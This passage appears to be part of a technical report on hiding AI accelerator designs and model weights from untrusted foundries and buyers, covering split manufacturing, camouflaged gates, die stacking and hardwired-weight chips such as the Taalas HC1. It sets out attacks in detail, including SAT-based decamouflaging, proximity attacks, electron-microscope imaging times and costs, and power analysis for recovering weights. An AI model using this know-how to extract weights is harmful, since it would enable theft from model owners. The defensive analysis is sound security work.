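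Accelerators may be easier to reconstruct than their size suggests, because they contain the same multiplier circuit thousands of times. An attacker who works out one copy can apply the answer to the rest. Results from the test circuits do not show how much this would help.

The height of the split matters as much as the attack. In *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (2020), splitting superblue1, a large IBM test circuit, at M8 leaves only 1.2% as many unconnected pins as splitting it at M2. A split at M8 is cheap because the trusted factory makes only coarse wires, but the foundry sees almost the whole design. A split at M1 hides most of the wiring, but the trusted factory has to print M2. In the 45 nm example, M2 has a pitch of 140 nm, barely coarser than that of M1, so the trusted factory would have to be nearly as capable as the untrusted foundry.

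### Lifted wires and misleading layouts

Rajendran and colleagues proposed swapping some of the pins on the edges of the blocks, so that the nearest pin is sometimes the wrong one. The attack still recovered 87% of the connections, but the mistakes made an average of 42% of the reconstructed circuit's output bits wrong, compared with less than 6% for most circuits without the defense. The ideal for the defender is 50%, because an attacker could invert the outputs of a circuit that is always wrong. The result is less reassuring if the attacker wants to understand the design or find a place for a trojan, since most of the structure is still correct.

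Another defense is wire lifting, which moves selected wires above the split. Normally, a hidden wire runs part of the way through the lower layers, leaving a stub that points towards its partner. A lifted wire goes up close to the gate at each end, so the stub reveals little about where the wire leads. Patnaik and colleagues force wires upwards with special "elevating cells" and by blocking routes in the lower layers. According to Knechtel and colleagues, the network-flow attack recovered none of the connections protected by an early version of this method. The 2021 version was also tested against the deep-learning attack. Like raising k, lifting uses up the limited room for wires in the upper layers.

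Designers can also change where the gates are placed. Sengupta, Patnaik and colleagues, in *Rethinking Split Manufacturing* (2017), rearranged the gates so that the distance between them reveals less about which ones are connected. Knechtel and colleagues consider randomized placement the most secure option when the split is at M1, but say that it scales poorly and is expensive for large designs. It also works less well when the split is at a higher layer, because the tools still have to connect the scattered gates, and some of the wires they use end up in the part that the foundry can see.

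Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues (2018), in *Raise Your Game for Split Manufacturing*, went further by randomly changing some of the connections in the netlist before the software placed and wired the circuit. They then restored the correct connections in the upper layers. The foundry therefore sees a plausible layout whose clues point to the wrong circuit.

*A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (2019) describes a defense based on secret keys. The designer adds gates that make the circuit misbehave unless they receive the correct key bits, which the upper wires supply. As with any sound encryption, the foundry may know exactly how the method works and still lack the key.

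The main published attacks on the FEOL/BEOL split date from 2013 to 2021, and no major new one seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Recent work on defenses has turned towards packages with several dies. *Leveraging 3D Technologies for Hardware Security* (2025) argues that ordinary splitting works well in most cases but stacked dies offer more benefits. *2.5D Root of Trust* (2026) proposes hiding the connections between dies in the interposer, which the factories making the dies never see. Since large accelerators already have an interposer, this would disrupt production less than moving half-finished wafers between factories. But the method would hide only the wires between dies, and the connection between a compute die and its HBM follows a published standard.

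### What splitting does for a model's weights

The layout of a programmable accelerator contains no weights, so splitting it hides none from the factory. Splitting can still protect weights indirectly by hiding the circuits that guard them. If the accelerator decrypts its weights, a foundry that knows where the key is stored and which wires carry it to the decryption circuit could attach a trojan there. It could also pass the location to a team with a laser, whose attack is much easier if they know the layout. Key storage is a small part of the chip, so it is practical to lift most of its wires.

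The paths that carry the weights are harder to conceal. The HBM interface has to be near the die edge facing the memory, and multipliers are easy to recognize because there are so many of them. Rajendran and colleagues note that the wires inside a block usually run in the lower layers, so splitting at a high layer would leave each multiplier largely complete. An attacker who wants to insert a trojan that leaks weights needs only one good place to read them after decryption.

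*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) describes a scenario in which a malicious foundry or an outside supplier of circuit designs alters the multiply-and-add units so that they wear out early and make errors. This is sabotage rather than theft, but someone who can alter these circuits could also try to make them leak the weights. Split manufacturing would not stop the supplier, because the altered circuit is already in the design when the layout is divided.

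Designers can also make a trojan less useful by denying it readable data. *Propelling Innovation to Defeat Data-Leakage Hardware Trojans* (2024) describes a scheme called RECORD, in which a foundry makes the main logic and a trusted factory makes the circuits that handle its inputs and outputs. The trusted circuits scramble the data with a random bit that the main logic never receives, so a trojan in that logic cannot leak anything intelligible. This fits the problem of weight theft better than hiding wires does, but extending it to an accelerator would probably be expensive because the multipliers would have to work correctly on scrambled data.

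None of this stops a buyer, who receives the finished chip with all its layers. Patnaik and colleagues state in the 2019 paper that split manufacturing cannot protect against malicious end users. A reverse engineer working from the front of the die reaches the upper wiring layers first, and they are the easiest to photograph. At M8, where the wire pitch is 800 nm, even the 90 nm pixels calculated earlier for a large die would give almost nine pixels per pitch.

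Once the chip is on sale, the FEOL foundry can buy a copy, photograph its upper layers and combine the images with the layout it already has. It may not need to open the chip. Knechtel and colleagues describe a 2018 attack by Chen and Vemuri that uses a working chip to test guesses about the missing wires. Once it knew the whole design, the foundry could plant a trojan in the wafers it makes for later batches. It would also have a head start on the next chip, since designers reuse large parts of earlier ones. Patnaik and colleagues therefore argue that every version of a chip needs camouflaging as well as splitting.

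## Stacking dies to hide connections

Ordinary split manufacturing requires a trusted factory to finish another company's half-made wafers. Stacking eases this problem because each foundry makes a complete die, with its own transistors and wiring, and a trusted company adds the secret connections between the dies. Knechtel, Patnaik and Sinanoglu (2019), in *3D Integration*, trace the idea to a 2008 paper by Tezzaron Semiconductor. As with ordinary split manufacturing, the buyer still receives every layer of the chip, including the secret connections, so the more ambitious designs combine stacking with camouflaging.

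### Where the connections run

In a 2.5D package, the connections between dies are wires in the interposer. The foundry that makes a die sees all of that die but none of these wires. An interposer needs only coarse wiring, so a trusted factory with old equipment can make it.

Through-silicon vias (TSVs) are metal plugs that run vertically through a die, for example to connect the dies of an HBM stack. They are large compared with ordinary wires, which limits how many a design can have. The foundry usually forms them along with the rest of the die, so it knows where they are but not what they connect to in the dies above and below.

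Face-to-face bonding turns one die over and joins the top wiring layers of the two dies, pad to pad. The foundries make the pads, and another company can do the joining. Bonding alone hides little from a foundry that makes both dies, because it can lay one layout over the other and see which pads meet. To hide the connections, the bonding company has to add wiring between the dies.

In monolithic 3D integration, a factory builds a second layer of transistors directly on top of the first and connects the two with ordinary vias, the small vertical connections that also link wiring layers. One factory builds both layers, so it sees the whole design. The technique does help against buyers, because the short vertical connections reduce the overhead of camouflaging.

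More companies handle a stacked chip than a flat one, and Knechtel and colleagues caution that this may give attackers new opportunities to insert trojans. Liu, Xing and colleagues, in *Security Advantages and Challenges of 3D Heterogenous Integration*, also warn that 3D integration may create new attack surfaces.

The early 2.5D schemes hid only wires and added considerable overhead. One approach, k-security, makes each gate look like at least k − 1 others. Patnaik and colleagues report that on a test circuit of about 160 gates, a security level of 8 added 61% to power, 82% to delay and 207% to area. A later 2.5D scheme by Xie and co-authors added an average of 13.6% to power and 11.5% to delay over seven small circuits, not counting the interposer.

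The interposer can also contain transistors, which makes it "active" and lets the designer hide gates as well as wires. *Leveraging 3D Technologies for Hardware Security*, by Gu, Li and colleagues, considers what this would cost. Gu and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint in August 2025, but it describes the technology of a decade earlier. They had presented it in May 2016 at the Great Lakes Symposium on VLSI, a chip design conference, and its newest references date from 2015.

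Adding transistors to an interposer lowers its yield, the share of finished pieces that work, because there is more for manufacturing defects to damage. Gu and colleagues took the following yields from a 2015 study by Kannan and co-authors.

| Part of the interposer that has transistors | Yield at 500 defects per m² | Yield at 2,000 defects per m² |
|---|---|---|
| None (passive) | 98.5% | 94.1% |
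| 1% | 98.4% | 93.9% |
| 10% | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| All | 87.2% | 61.5% |

At the highest defect density, a factory would throw away 38.5% of fully active interposers but only 5.9% of passive ones. Using a tenth of the area for transistors lowers the yield by less than two percentage points, so a designer could put a small secret circuit on the interposer, such as the store for an encryption key.

Knechtel and colleagues propose using an active interposer from an old but trusted factory to monitor all traffic between untrusted dies. Monitoring all of it would be demanding in an accelerator, where the HBM traffic also crosses the interposer. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) cautions that proposals that instead put security in one central die monitor only part of the system's traffic, so a malicious die elsewhere in the package may bypass the central one.

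### Camouflaged gates and the SAT attack

A buyer can strip and photograph an interposer like any other wiring, so hiding a circuit from buyers requires camouflage. *Designing with Deception* (Fan, Koblah and Forte, 2025) divides camouflage methods into those that disguise gates, so that one shape could have several functions, and those that disguise the connections between gates. A common way to disguise a gate is to include dummy contacts, which look real but don't conduct. The pattern of real and dummy contacts determines the gate's function.

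Camouflaged gates are larger and slower than standard gates and use more power. Gu and colleagues cite 4 times the area, 1.5 times the delay and 5 times the power of a standard cell, based on 2013 research by Rajendran, Sam and co-authors. For a cell from that research that can be a NAND, NOR or XOR gate, Knechtel and colleagues give 4 times the area, 1.6 times the delay and 5.5 times the power of an ordinary NAND gate. Camouflaging half of a design with such cells adds about 150% to both power and area, according to Patnaik and colleagues. Designers therefore wanted to know how few gates they could camouflage and still be safe.

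The 2013 research suggested that camouflaging very few gates would be enough. If 63 well-chosen gates were camouflaged in a circuit of more than 2,400, an attacker would supposedly need several thousand years to identify them, even at a billion test inputs per second. *Integrated Circuit (IC) Decamouflaging* (2015) showed that an attacker could identify the same number of gates, chosen in the same way, within minutes. The attack uses a SAT solver, a program that either finds values that make a logical formula true or proves that there are none.

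Suppose photographs show a gate with inputs a and b that could be either a NAND or a NOR.

| a | b | Output if NAND | Output if NOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The inputs 00 and 11 are useless to the attacker because NAND and NOR gates give the same output for each. If a working chip outputs 1 for the input 01, the gate is a NAND, and if it outputs 0, the gate is a NOR.

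In a real circuit, the gate is usually surrounded by other gates. The attacker has to find values for the chip's external inputs that put 0 and 1 on the gate and also let its output affect something visible outside the chip. The SAT solver does this search. *High-Level Approaches to Hardware Security* (2022) describes the setup, called a miter, as two copies of the circuit that receive the same inputs. The solver can assign different functions to the camouflaged gates in each copy, and it looks for an input that makes the two copies produce different outputs.

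The attacker then applies that input to a working chip and records the output. From then on, both copies have to reproduce this output, which rules out some candidates. The solver then searches for another input that makes the copies produce different outputs. When it can't find one, all remaining candidates behave identically, so the attacker can use any of them.

An enormous number of possible gate combinations doesn't by itself protect a circuit, because one output can rule out many of them. If the hidden gate feeds a second hidden NAND or NOR whose other input is c, there are four possible combinations. With a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, only a NAND followed by a NOR outputs 0. If the chip outputs 0, the attacker has identified both gates with a single query.

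The attack needs a working chip because photographs only narrow each gate down to a few candidates, and the attacker needs correct outputs to work out which ones the designer chose. A buyer can photograph a few chips and keep another intact to query. The foundry has no working chip until the product goes on sale, but it may not have to wait if it can get the data used to test finished chips, which lists inputs with their correct outputs.

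Registers make the attack harder because a chip's output usually depends on what they already contain. The early attacks therefore assumed that the attacker could set and read the registers through the scan chain, a circuit that links them for testing. Manufacturers can block access to the scan chain, but *Reverse Engineering Camouflaged Sequential Circuits Without Scan Access* (El Massad, Garg and Tripunitara, 2017) presents an attack that uses only the chip's normal inputs and outputs.

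Some defenses add structures that force the solver to make a huge number of queries, each of which rules out very few candidates. Knechtel and colleagues point out that a wrong candidate can survive so many queries only if its output is almost always right, so the attacker at least gets an approximate copy. An approximate copy of an encryption circuit would be a poor result for a thief, but a multiplier that is very rarely wrong might be good enough to run a neural network.

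Fan and colleagues use covert gates, which contain transistors that are permanently on or off but look normal under an electron microscope. Some of the gates' inputs therefore have no effect. The attacker can't tell from the images which gates are covert and has to suspect all of them, which makes the SAT problem much larger. Fan and colleagues also make an entire circuit look like a different one. They suggest that a security circuit could resemble a USB controller, or that a decoy could resemble an encryption circuit and erase the chip's data when attacked.

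They say they know of no published attack that has succeeded against covert gates. But they assume that sensors on the chip stop optical attacks, and a laser that shows which transistors are on is an obvious way to find transistors that never switch off.

Monolithic 3D might make it practical to camouflage more of a chip. Gu and colleagues attribute most of camouflaging's extra delay and power to additional wiring inside each cell, which vertical connections would shorten. In a 2018 study described by Knechtel and colleagues, Yan and co-authors designed camouflaged monolithic 3D cells and reported 25% more power, 15% more delay and 43% less area than ordinary flat gates. But the factory has to know which contacts are dummies, so the owner needs to trust a factory capable of an advanced process.

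Gu and colleagues also argue that stacked cells are harder to tell apart from the dummy cells around them, because a stacked cell can blend in on six faces, while a cell in a flat layout has only four edges. They did not test this, and a reverse engineer who photographs one layer at a time may not find the stacked cells much harder to distinguish.

### A trusted layer between two untrusted dies

The simplest way to use two dies is to have a trusted factory make the die that holds the secrets. Patnaik and colleagues tried this on a test system from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. They moved its satellite-navigation circuit, about 16% of the gates, to a 90 nm die from a trusted factory and left the rest on a 45 nm die. The area rose by 63%, the power by 30% and the delay by 15% compared with a single 45 nm die.

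The circuit takes up more area if the trusted factory is further behind. *Best of Both Worlds* (Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues, 2018) considers a trusted 180 nm factory, where the same circuit takes up about 12 times the area. To keep the two dies the same size, the designer can move no more than about 8% of the gates to the trusted factory. This would be enough for an accelerator's key store. It would suit the decryption circuits less well, because they have to keep up with the memory and old transistors are slow.

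The group's main scheme doesn't require a trusted foundry for either die, and a single foundry can make both. The designer first lays out the whole circuit as a normal flat chip and measures how much time each signal has to spare. Gates on the slowest paths go on the bottom die, and the rest go on the top die. The designer adjusts the timing threshold that separates the two groups until both dies are about equally full. Someone looking at one die then can't easily tell whether a path on it is complete.

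The design software then arranges the gates on each die separately. Optimizing the two dies together, as is normal, would place connected gates opposite one another, a pattern that proximity attacks exploit.

Next, the designer randomizes the vertical connections. A signal leaving the bottom die runs sideways through extra wiring, called redistribution layers, and reaches the top die at a random position. If the foundry lays one die's layout over the other, the pads that line up are no longer the ones connected to each other.

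The extra wiring also contains camouflaged switchboxes to hide the circuit from buyers. Each switchbox connects four incoming signals to four outgoing ones in one of 24 possible ways. Its real vias are made of magnesium, which conducts, and its dummy vias of magnesium oxide, which does not. Magnesium oxidizes quickly when someone opens the chip, so the two kinds become hard to tell apart. Both materials also dissolve quickly in etching liquids. Patnaik and colleagues take these properties from other groups' experiments.

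The foundry ships its finished wafers to a trusted facility, which builds the redistribution layers on one wafer, turns the other over and bonds it on top. As in ordinary split manufacturing, the trusted facility makes only coarse wiring.

Patnaik and colleagues tested the scheme on the DARPA system and on an openly published JPEG image-compression circuit. Both versions of each design run at 200 MHz. The silicon totals in the table are twice the area of one die.

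| | DARPA system, one die | DARPA system, two dies | JPEG circuit, one die | JPEG circuit, two dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of each die (mm²) | 2.33 | 1.18 | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| Total silicon (mm²) | 2.33 | 2.36 | 1.32 | 1.53 |
| Connections between dies | 0 | 6,447 | 0 | 6,707 |
| Power (mW) | 417.8 | 390.7 | 204.1 | 221.9 |

The paper reports area savings of 49% and 42% in the chip's footprint, but the total silicon area rises by 1% and 16%. Power falls by 6% in one case because stacking shortens the wires, and rises by 9% in the other because randomization lengthens them.

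These designs mostly kept each functional module on a single die. When Patnaik and colleagues also split individual modules of the DARPA system, connections rose to 20,863, power was about 10% higher than in the flat chip, and the speed dropped to 176 MHz. Dividing the large test circuits to get as many connections as possible added overheads of up to 60%. All these figures come from computer layouts, as the group did not manufacture a chip.

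The researchers also attacked their own scheme. To simulate an attack by the foundry, they wrote a new proximity attack and favored the attacker by assuming that the foundry already knows which four signals enter and leave each switchbox. In less than two minutes per circuit, the attack recovered around 30% or more of the netlist for most circuits, but about half of the output bits were wrong, which is close to ideal for the defender. But the foundry still sees every gate on both dies and could look for the key store among them.

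To test an attack by the buyer, they ran a SAT attack on the switchboxes. It solved four small circuits in 8 to 16 hours each. The smallest took ten hours in the timing-based division, where it has 56 connections between its dies, enough for 14 switchboxes and about 2 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements. On four larger circuits, the smallest of which has about 24,000 gates, the attack had not finished after 72 hours. This shows that the attack gets harder as circuits grow, but a three-day test is weak evidence of what an attacker with months and a large budget could do. Solvers and computers have also improved since 2019.

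One version of the scheme, designed to stop trojans, gave the foundry a 0.25% chance of altering the right gate in the largest test circuit, even if it had the complete netlist.

### Taking a stack apart

Gu and colleagues also claim that, because 3D integration bonds the layers together, they "cannot be removed without harming the normal functionality" of the chip. They offer no experiment, but the claim is plausible, since grinding away one die would cut the power and signals that pass through it to the next. If they are right, it would be much harder to put a needle or an ion beam on a live wire inside the stack.

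Stacking does not stop someone who only wants the circuit, because recovering a netlist destroys samples anyway. A buyer can sacrifice some stacks for imaging and keep a working one for the SAT attack. The stack has about twice as many layers to strip, so there are more chances for mistakes, but the buyer can use separate samples for the top and bottom dies.

Stacking also doesn't protect every die equally against optical attacks. Gu and colleagues expect the layers above a die to shield it, but in a face-to-face stack, the fronts of the two dies meet in the middle and their backs point outwards. The back of the bottom die faces the circuit board, behind the package's connections, while the back of the top die faces the cooler and may be open to a laser. A designer should therefore put the encryption keys on the bottom die.

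Knechtel and colleagues propose bonding the dies back to back, so that each die protects the other's vulnerable back. Shield wires would cover the two outward-facing fronts, and TSVs around the edges would join them into a closed cage. Such wires can detect a cut or a short circuit. The paper presents the idea only as a concept and mentions that earlier researchers had dismissed back-to-back stacking as impractical.

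*Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* notes that most, if not all, of the published physical attacks on language-model systems used ordinary single-die chips. It predicts that attacks on multi-die systems will be just as realistic, but there are few public experiments to support either that view or the confidence of Gu and colleagues.

Two manufacturing changes since 2016 affect the argument. The first is hybrid bonding, which fuses the copper pads and surrounding insulation of two dies directly. This leaves no gap to pry open and no solder to melt, so an attacker would have to grind or etch through one die to reach the other. Public research on stripping such stacks layer by layer is hard to find. The pads are easy to see, though, because they are micrometres apart and an electron microscope resolves much finer wires. X-rays could also image them without opening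 the stack.

Hybrid bonding makes the scheme of Patnaik and colleagues more practical. If the connections in the two-die DARPA system were spread evenly, they would be about 13.5 micrometres apart, or 7.5 micrometres in the version with split modules. Current hybrid bonding can place pads less than 10 micrometres apart, so it could provide this many connections.

The second change is backside power delivery, which moves the power wiring from the front of the die to the back and leaves the signal wires on the front. Electronics360 explains that the metal on the back blocks the access engineers need to find faults. It also blocks an attacker's laser. Removing the metal would expose the transistors but cut their power, so the attacker would lose the live data. *3-D CMOS Chip Stacking for Security ICs* (Monta, Sonoda and colleagues, 2021) combines both ideas in stacks of security chips with power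 wiring buried in the back of the silicon.

Backside power wiring is less of an obstacle to someone who wants to photograph the layers. The reverse engineer also has to strip the power wiring behind the transistors, but its lines are coarse and regular. Starting from the back even helps, because the reverse engineer reaches the transistors and the lowest signal wires, which are the hardest to image, before errors in flatness have built up.

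NVIDIA's B200 still has its power wiring on the front, so today's accelerators don't benefit from this protection. The protection may also weaken over time, because manufacturers have to find faults in chips with backside power, and any new method they develop for looking inside a running chip could help an attacker.

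## Chips with the weights built into the wiring

A few designers have built or proposed chips that hold the weights of one model as a fixed pattern of wires and transistors. Photographing the layers that encode the weights reveals the model, so hiding those layers keeps it secret.

Chips with hardwired weights are built mainly to make AI faster and cheaper, rather than to keep the weights secret. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic names slow responses and high costs as the two barriers to wider use of AI. A hardwired chip doesn't have to fetch weights repeatedly from memory, which slows an ordinary accelerator.

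### Mask ROM in the Taalas HC1

Taalas, a Toronto start-up run by Ljubisa Bajic, released the HC1 in February 2026. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* describes an 815 mm² chip with 53 billion transistors, made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC in a 6 nm process. The chip runs Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights that Meta publishes openly, so it has no secret weights to protect.

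The weights are in mask ROM. SRAM beside it holds the key-value cache and any adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that tune a model for a particular task. Bajic told The Next Platform that a single transistor stores four bits and does the multiplication, but he would not explain how. The four-bit figure may not apply to the whole HC1. *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (Willison, 2026) quotes Taalas as saying that the chip combines 3-bit and 6-bit weights and that the next generation will use 4-bit weights.

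Taalas reportedly changes two metal layers to put a new model on the chip, which has more than 100 layers in total according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). Taalas says it needs about two months to turn a set of weights into working cards, and that the chip runs at 17,000 tokens per second.

Reports about the successor, HC2, differ. SiliconANGLE describes a chip for models of about 20 billion weights, while Financial Express' *Taalas HC1 AI chip hype explained* describes a multi-chip platform for the largest models, planned for winter 2026. Both can be right if each chip holds 20 billion weights, the density Taalas gave for its next generation. A model with 1 trillion weights would then fill 50 chips, each with a different pattern. Taalas does not seem to have released HC2 as of mid-November 2026.

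AMD (2026) announced in August that it would buy Taalas and combine its technology with AMD's Instinct accelerators. The purchase closed in November for up to $2.9 billion, according to the Russian news report *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026). AMD has not said which accelerators will use the technology or when.

### Weights as the routes of wires

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, put the weights into the wiring alone. Their design takes advantage of the small number of values that a 4-bit weight can have. An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the products. With 16 possible values and thousands of inputs, many inputs share the same weight, and the circuit can add those inputs together before multiplying. For four inputs with the weights 3, 5, 3 and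 5:

3x₁ + 5x₂ + 3x₃ + 5x₄ = 3(x₁ + x₃) + 5(x₂ + x₄)

This takes two multiplications instead of four. Each neuron on the chip has 16 regions, one for each possible weight value, and a wire carries each input to the region that matches its weight. Each region adds up its inputs and multiplies the total by that weight once. The inputs arrive one bit at a time, so adding them only requires counting ones. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 120B, which the group used as its example, a neuron with 2,880 inputs needs 16 multipliers.

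The destination of a wire therefore encodes the weight. All of these wires run on metal layers M8 to M11, above transistors and lower wiring that are the same on every chip. The full model takes 16 chips of 827 mm² each. The chips can share 60 of about 70 masks, which lowers the estimated mask cost from $480 million to $65 million. New masks to change the weights in the same design would cost about $37 million.

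Liu and colleagues laid out the circuits in a 5 nm process and simulated the complete system, but did not manufacture a chip. Their design keeps the embedding table (the weights that turn each token into a list of numbers) in HBM, so those weights still have to be loaded from outside.

### Multipliers for a single number

*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) proposes a design for consumer devices that gives each nonzero weight its own multiplier. An ordinary multiplier has to handle any two numbers, but one that always multiplies by 7 can calculate 8x − x. Multiplying a binary number by 8 only shifts its digits three places, which takes wires but no gates, so the circuit needs only one subtractor. Li estimates that multiplying by a fixed weight and adding the result to a running total takes 243 gates, compared with 1,180 for the general circuit. Very small weights become zero and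 need no multiplier.

No ITA chip exists, but Li tested small pieces of the idea on an FPGA. There, 64 fixed multipliers took 788 basic logic blocks, while 64 general ones took 1,425. A hardwired network with 16,384 weights never ran because it needed more than three times as many blocks as the FPGA had.

The projected chip sizes are doubtful. Li fits a model with 1.1 billion weights onto a 520 mm² die in a 28 nm process, or 0.47 square micrometres per weight. Liu and colleagues estimate that a straightforward design with fixed multipliers would take 176,000 mm² for gpt-oss 120B, or about 1.5 square micrometres per weight, even in a 5 nm process with far smaller transistors. Li also calculates that storing the bits alone would take 528 mm², slightly more than the whole die, before adding any wiring or control circuits. A real ITA would probably be much larger and so take longer to photograph.

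| | HC1 | Hardwired-Neurons LPU | ITA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss 120B | Llama-2-7B |
| Where the weights are | Mask ROM | Routes of wires on M8–M11 | Gates and wires of fixed multipliers |
| What changes with the model | Two metal layers | About 10 of 70 masks | Probably most layers |
| Process | 6 nm | 5 nm | 28 nm |
| Silicon | 815 mm² | 16 chips of 827 mm² | 3,680 mm² in eight dies (claimed) |
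| Evidence | Working chip | Layout and simulation | Estimates and FPGA tests |

### Who receives the model

Liu and colleagues do not discuss security, and Li considers only attackers who have the finished device, so any account of what the factory learns is an inference from the designs.

A factory that makes all the layers already has the weights in its mask files, so it can copy them exactly, without using a microscope. The model's developer may also have to give the weights to a chip designer such as Taalas, which turns them into a layout.

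Split manufacturing would therefore protect the weights themselves if a trusted factory made the layers that hold them. The Hardwired-Neurons LPU is well suited to this. The untrusted foundry could make wafers up to M7, and a trusted factory could add the layers above. The attacks on split manufacturing described earlier use clues in the lower layers to work out the missing wires. Here the lower layers are identical for every model of the same shape, so they contain no clue to the weights.

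The trusted factory would still need fairly good equipment. Liu and colleagues chose the upper layers because deep-ultraviolet lithography, the older and cheaper way of printing chips, can make them. A single exposure can print wires 40 to 45 nm wide, at a pitch of 80 to 90 nm. The 45 nm process described earlier has a pitch of 130 nm on its finest layer, so a factory limited to that process might not be able to print wires this fine.

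Taalas has not said which two layers it changes on the HC1. If they are low in the stack, the trusted factory would have to make every layer above them too, because sending the wafers back to the foundry for finishing would let the foundry inspect the weights. ITA would be harder to split because its weights determine which gates the foundry makes. The foundry could therefore learn something about the weights from the transistors alone. A missing multiplier means a weight of zero, and the number of adders shows roughly how complicated the weight is.

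Buyers still receive every layer of the chip. Financial Express reports that Taalas sells the HC1 as hardware and also offers it as an online service. If someone read the weights of a secret model from one chip, the model's owner could not change them in the chips already sold. A tamper sensor could not trigger their erasure either, because the weights are fixed in the pattern of the metal.

Chips rejected for defects also need guarding, because a defect usually ruins only a small part of a die and leaves nearly all the weights readable. By Li's figures, 29 of the 115 dies on each wafer would fail, and each would be an almost complete copy of the model. The owner would have to destroy these rejects, and later the worn-out chips, because they can't be wiped.

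An analyst could also practise on the HC1 by photographing it and checking each guess about the ROM's structure against Meta's published weights, allowing for the rounding Taalas applied. If Taalas used the same base design for a secret model, most of that work would carry over.

Hardwiring improves protection against remote attackers. No weights cross a bus or sit in memory that software can read, so someone who takes over the host computer can use the model but cannot simply copy its files. The developer could hardwire most of the model and load the rest. Li suggests keeping some matrices in on-chip SRAM so that they can be updated. Photographs of such a chip would not show the weights stored there, but those weights need the same protection as the weights in any other accelerator.

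### How long it takes to photograph the weights

A buyer who strips an HC1 needs detailed pictures of only the two layers that hold the weights, plus a small sample of the others to learn how the ROM works. At 10 nm per pixel, an image of one layer of the 815 mm² chip would contain about 8.2 trillion pixels. One microscope capturing 10 million pixels per second would take 9.4 days to image the layer. At one byte per pixel, the image would occupy about 8 terabytes, in more than 80,000 tiles of 10,000 by 10,000 pixels.

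Both the pixel size and the speed are assumptions. Pixels of 10 nm are small enough for the 40 nm wires that deep-ultraviolet lithography prints in one exposure, since each wire would be four pixels wide. They are too coarse for the finest wires extreme-ultraviolet lithography can print, which are about 13 nm wide according to Liu and colleagues. The HC1 has roughly 0.1 square micrometres of die per weight, or about 1,000 pixels, so 10 nm is a reasonable guess unless the pattern depends on the finest features.

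The speed is less certain. At ten million pixels per second, the electron beam spends 100 nanoseconds on each spot, and less time per spot makes the image noisier. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to move the sample, refocus and overlap the tiles. The table shows how much the result depends on the two numbers.

| Pixel width | 1 million pixels/s | 10 million pixels/s | 100 million pixels/s |
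|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm | 377 days | 38 days | 3.8 days |
| 10 nm | 94 days | 9.4 days | 23 hours |
| 20 nm | 24 days | 2.4 days | 6 hours |

A well-funded team could handle even the slowest case by buying several chips and using several microscopes. Imaging time grows in proportion to the size of the model. The neuron circuits of the 16-chip LPU cover about 9,200 mm². Imaging the four metal layers that hold the weights, at 10 nm per pixel and 10 million pixels per second, would take one microscope about 14 months or ten microscopes about six weeks.

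The pictures don't have to be perfect, because language models work despite some error in their weights. Li cites research in which rounding the weights to four or even three bits reduced accuracy by less than 1%. This does not directly show how many weights can be misread, because misreading makes large errors in a few weights rather than small errors in nearly all of them, as rounding does.

Replacing some weights with random ones can be roughly compared with rounding all of them, using the average squared error. Let σ² be the variance of the weights, a measure of how widely they are spread. If a fraction p of the weights is replaced by random weights with the same spread, the average squared error is 2pσ². If every weight is instead rounded to one of 16 evenly spaced values between −3σ and 3σ, the values are 0.4σ apart and the average squared error is (0.4σ)² ÷ 12, or about 0.013σ². The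 two errors are equal when p is about 0.7%, or one weight in 150.

By this estimate, a model that still works after 4-bit rounding might also work with tens of millions of its 8 billion weights misread. The estimate assumes that the errors are random and that all weights matter about equally. The tolerable number could be far lower if a few weights matter much more than the rest. The attacker can also reduce errors by taking the majority of three independent readings of each weight, which lowers a random error rate of 1% to about 0.03%. The finished copy can then be checked against the outputs of an intact chip.

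### The $50,000 barrier

Li claims that ITA raises the cost of extracting a model from $2,000 to more than $50,000. The higher figure is supposed to cover physical reverse engineering, but it doesn't match Li's own estimates of the time and equipment needed. Li expects the work to take three to six months on a 28 nm chip, using equipment that costs $500,000 to $2 million to buy or $5,000 to $10,000 a day to rent.

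| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Renting throughout | 90 days × $5,000 = $450,000 | 180 days × $10,000 = $1.8 million |
| Buying the equipment | $500,000 | $2 million |

These costs, excluding salaries, are 9 to 40 times the claimed $50,000 barrier. At the quoted rates, $50,000 pays for five to ten days in the laboratory. That could be enough if most of the three to six months were spent analysing images on ordinary computers. But imaging a single layer of a 520 mm² die would take about six days under the assumptions used for the HC1, and ITA's weights are spread over many layers.

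So photographing an ITA chip would probably cost much more than Li claims. The expense might not be worthwhile for a thief targeting a specialized model that cost $500,000 to train, but even $2 million is little compared with the cost of training a model for more than $50 million. Li recommends extra protection for such expensive models with secure boot, which checks a device's software when it starts, and physical unclonable functions, which derive a secret from tiny differences between chips, but neither would by itself hide a pattern of wires.

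A cheaper attack may be to measure the chip's power consumption instead of photographing it. Li acknowledges that fixed weights produce repeatable power patterns, and that someone with physical access could measure these over millions of cycles and recover the weights statistically. The instruments Li lists cost about $70,000. Li adds that existing power analysis targets keys of 128 to 256 bits, so recovering billions of weights would require new techniques. Masking the logic and adding electrical noise could help, but would increase area and power by 10% to 20%.

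### Recovering a matrix from its inputs and outputs

ITA has another weakness, which Li does not mention in the security analysis. The buyer owns the host computer and can read or change everything that passes between it and the device. The device runs only part of the model. The host turns text into lists of numbers called activations and sends them to the device, which multiplies them by its hardwired matrices and returns the results, which Li calls projections. The host then carries out attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to earlier ones, and sends the result back to the device.

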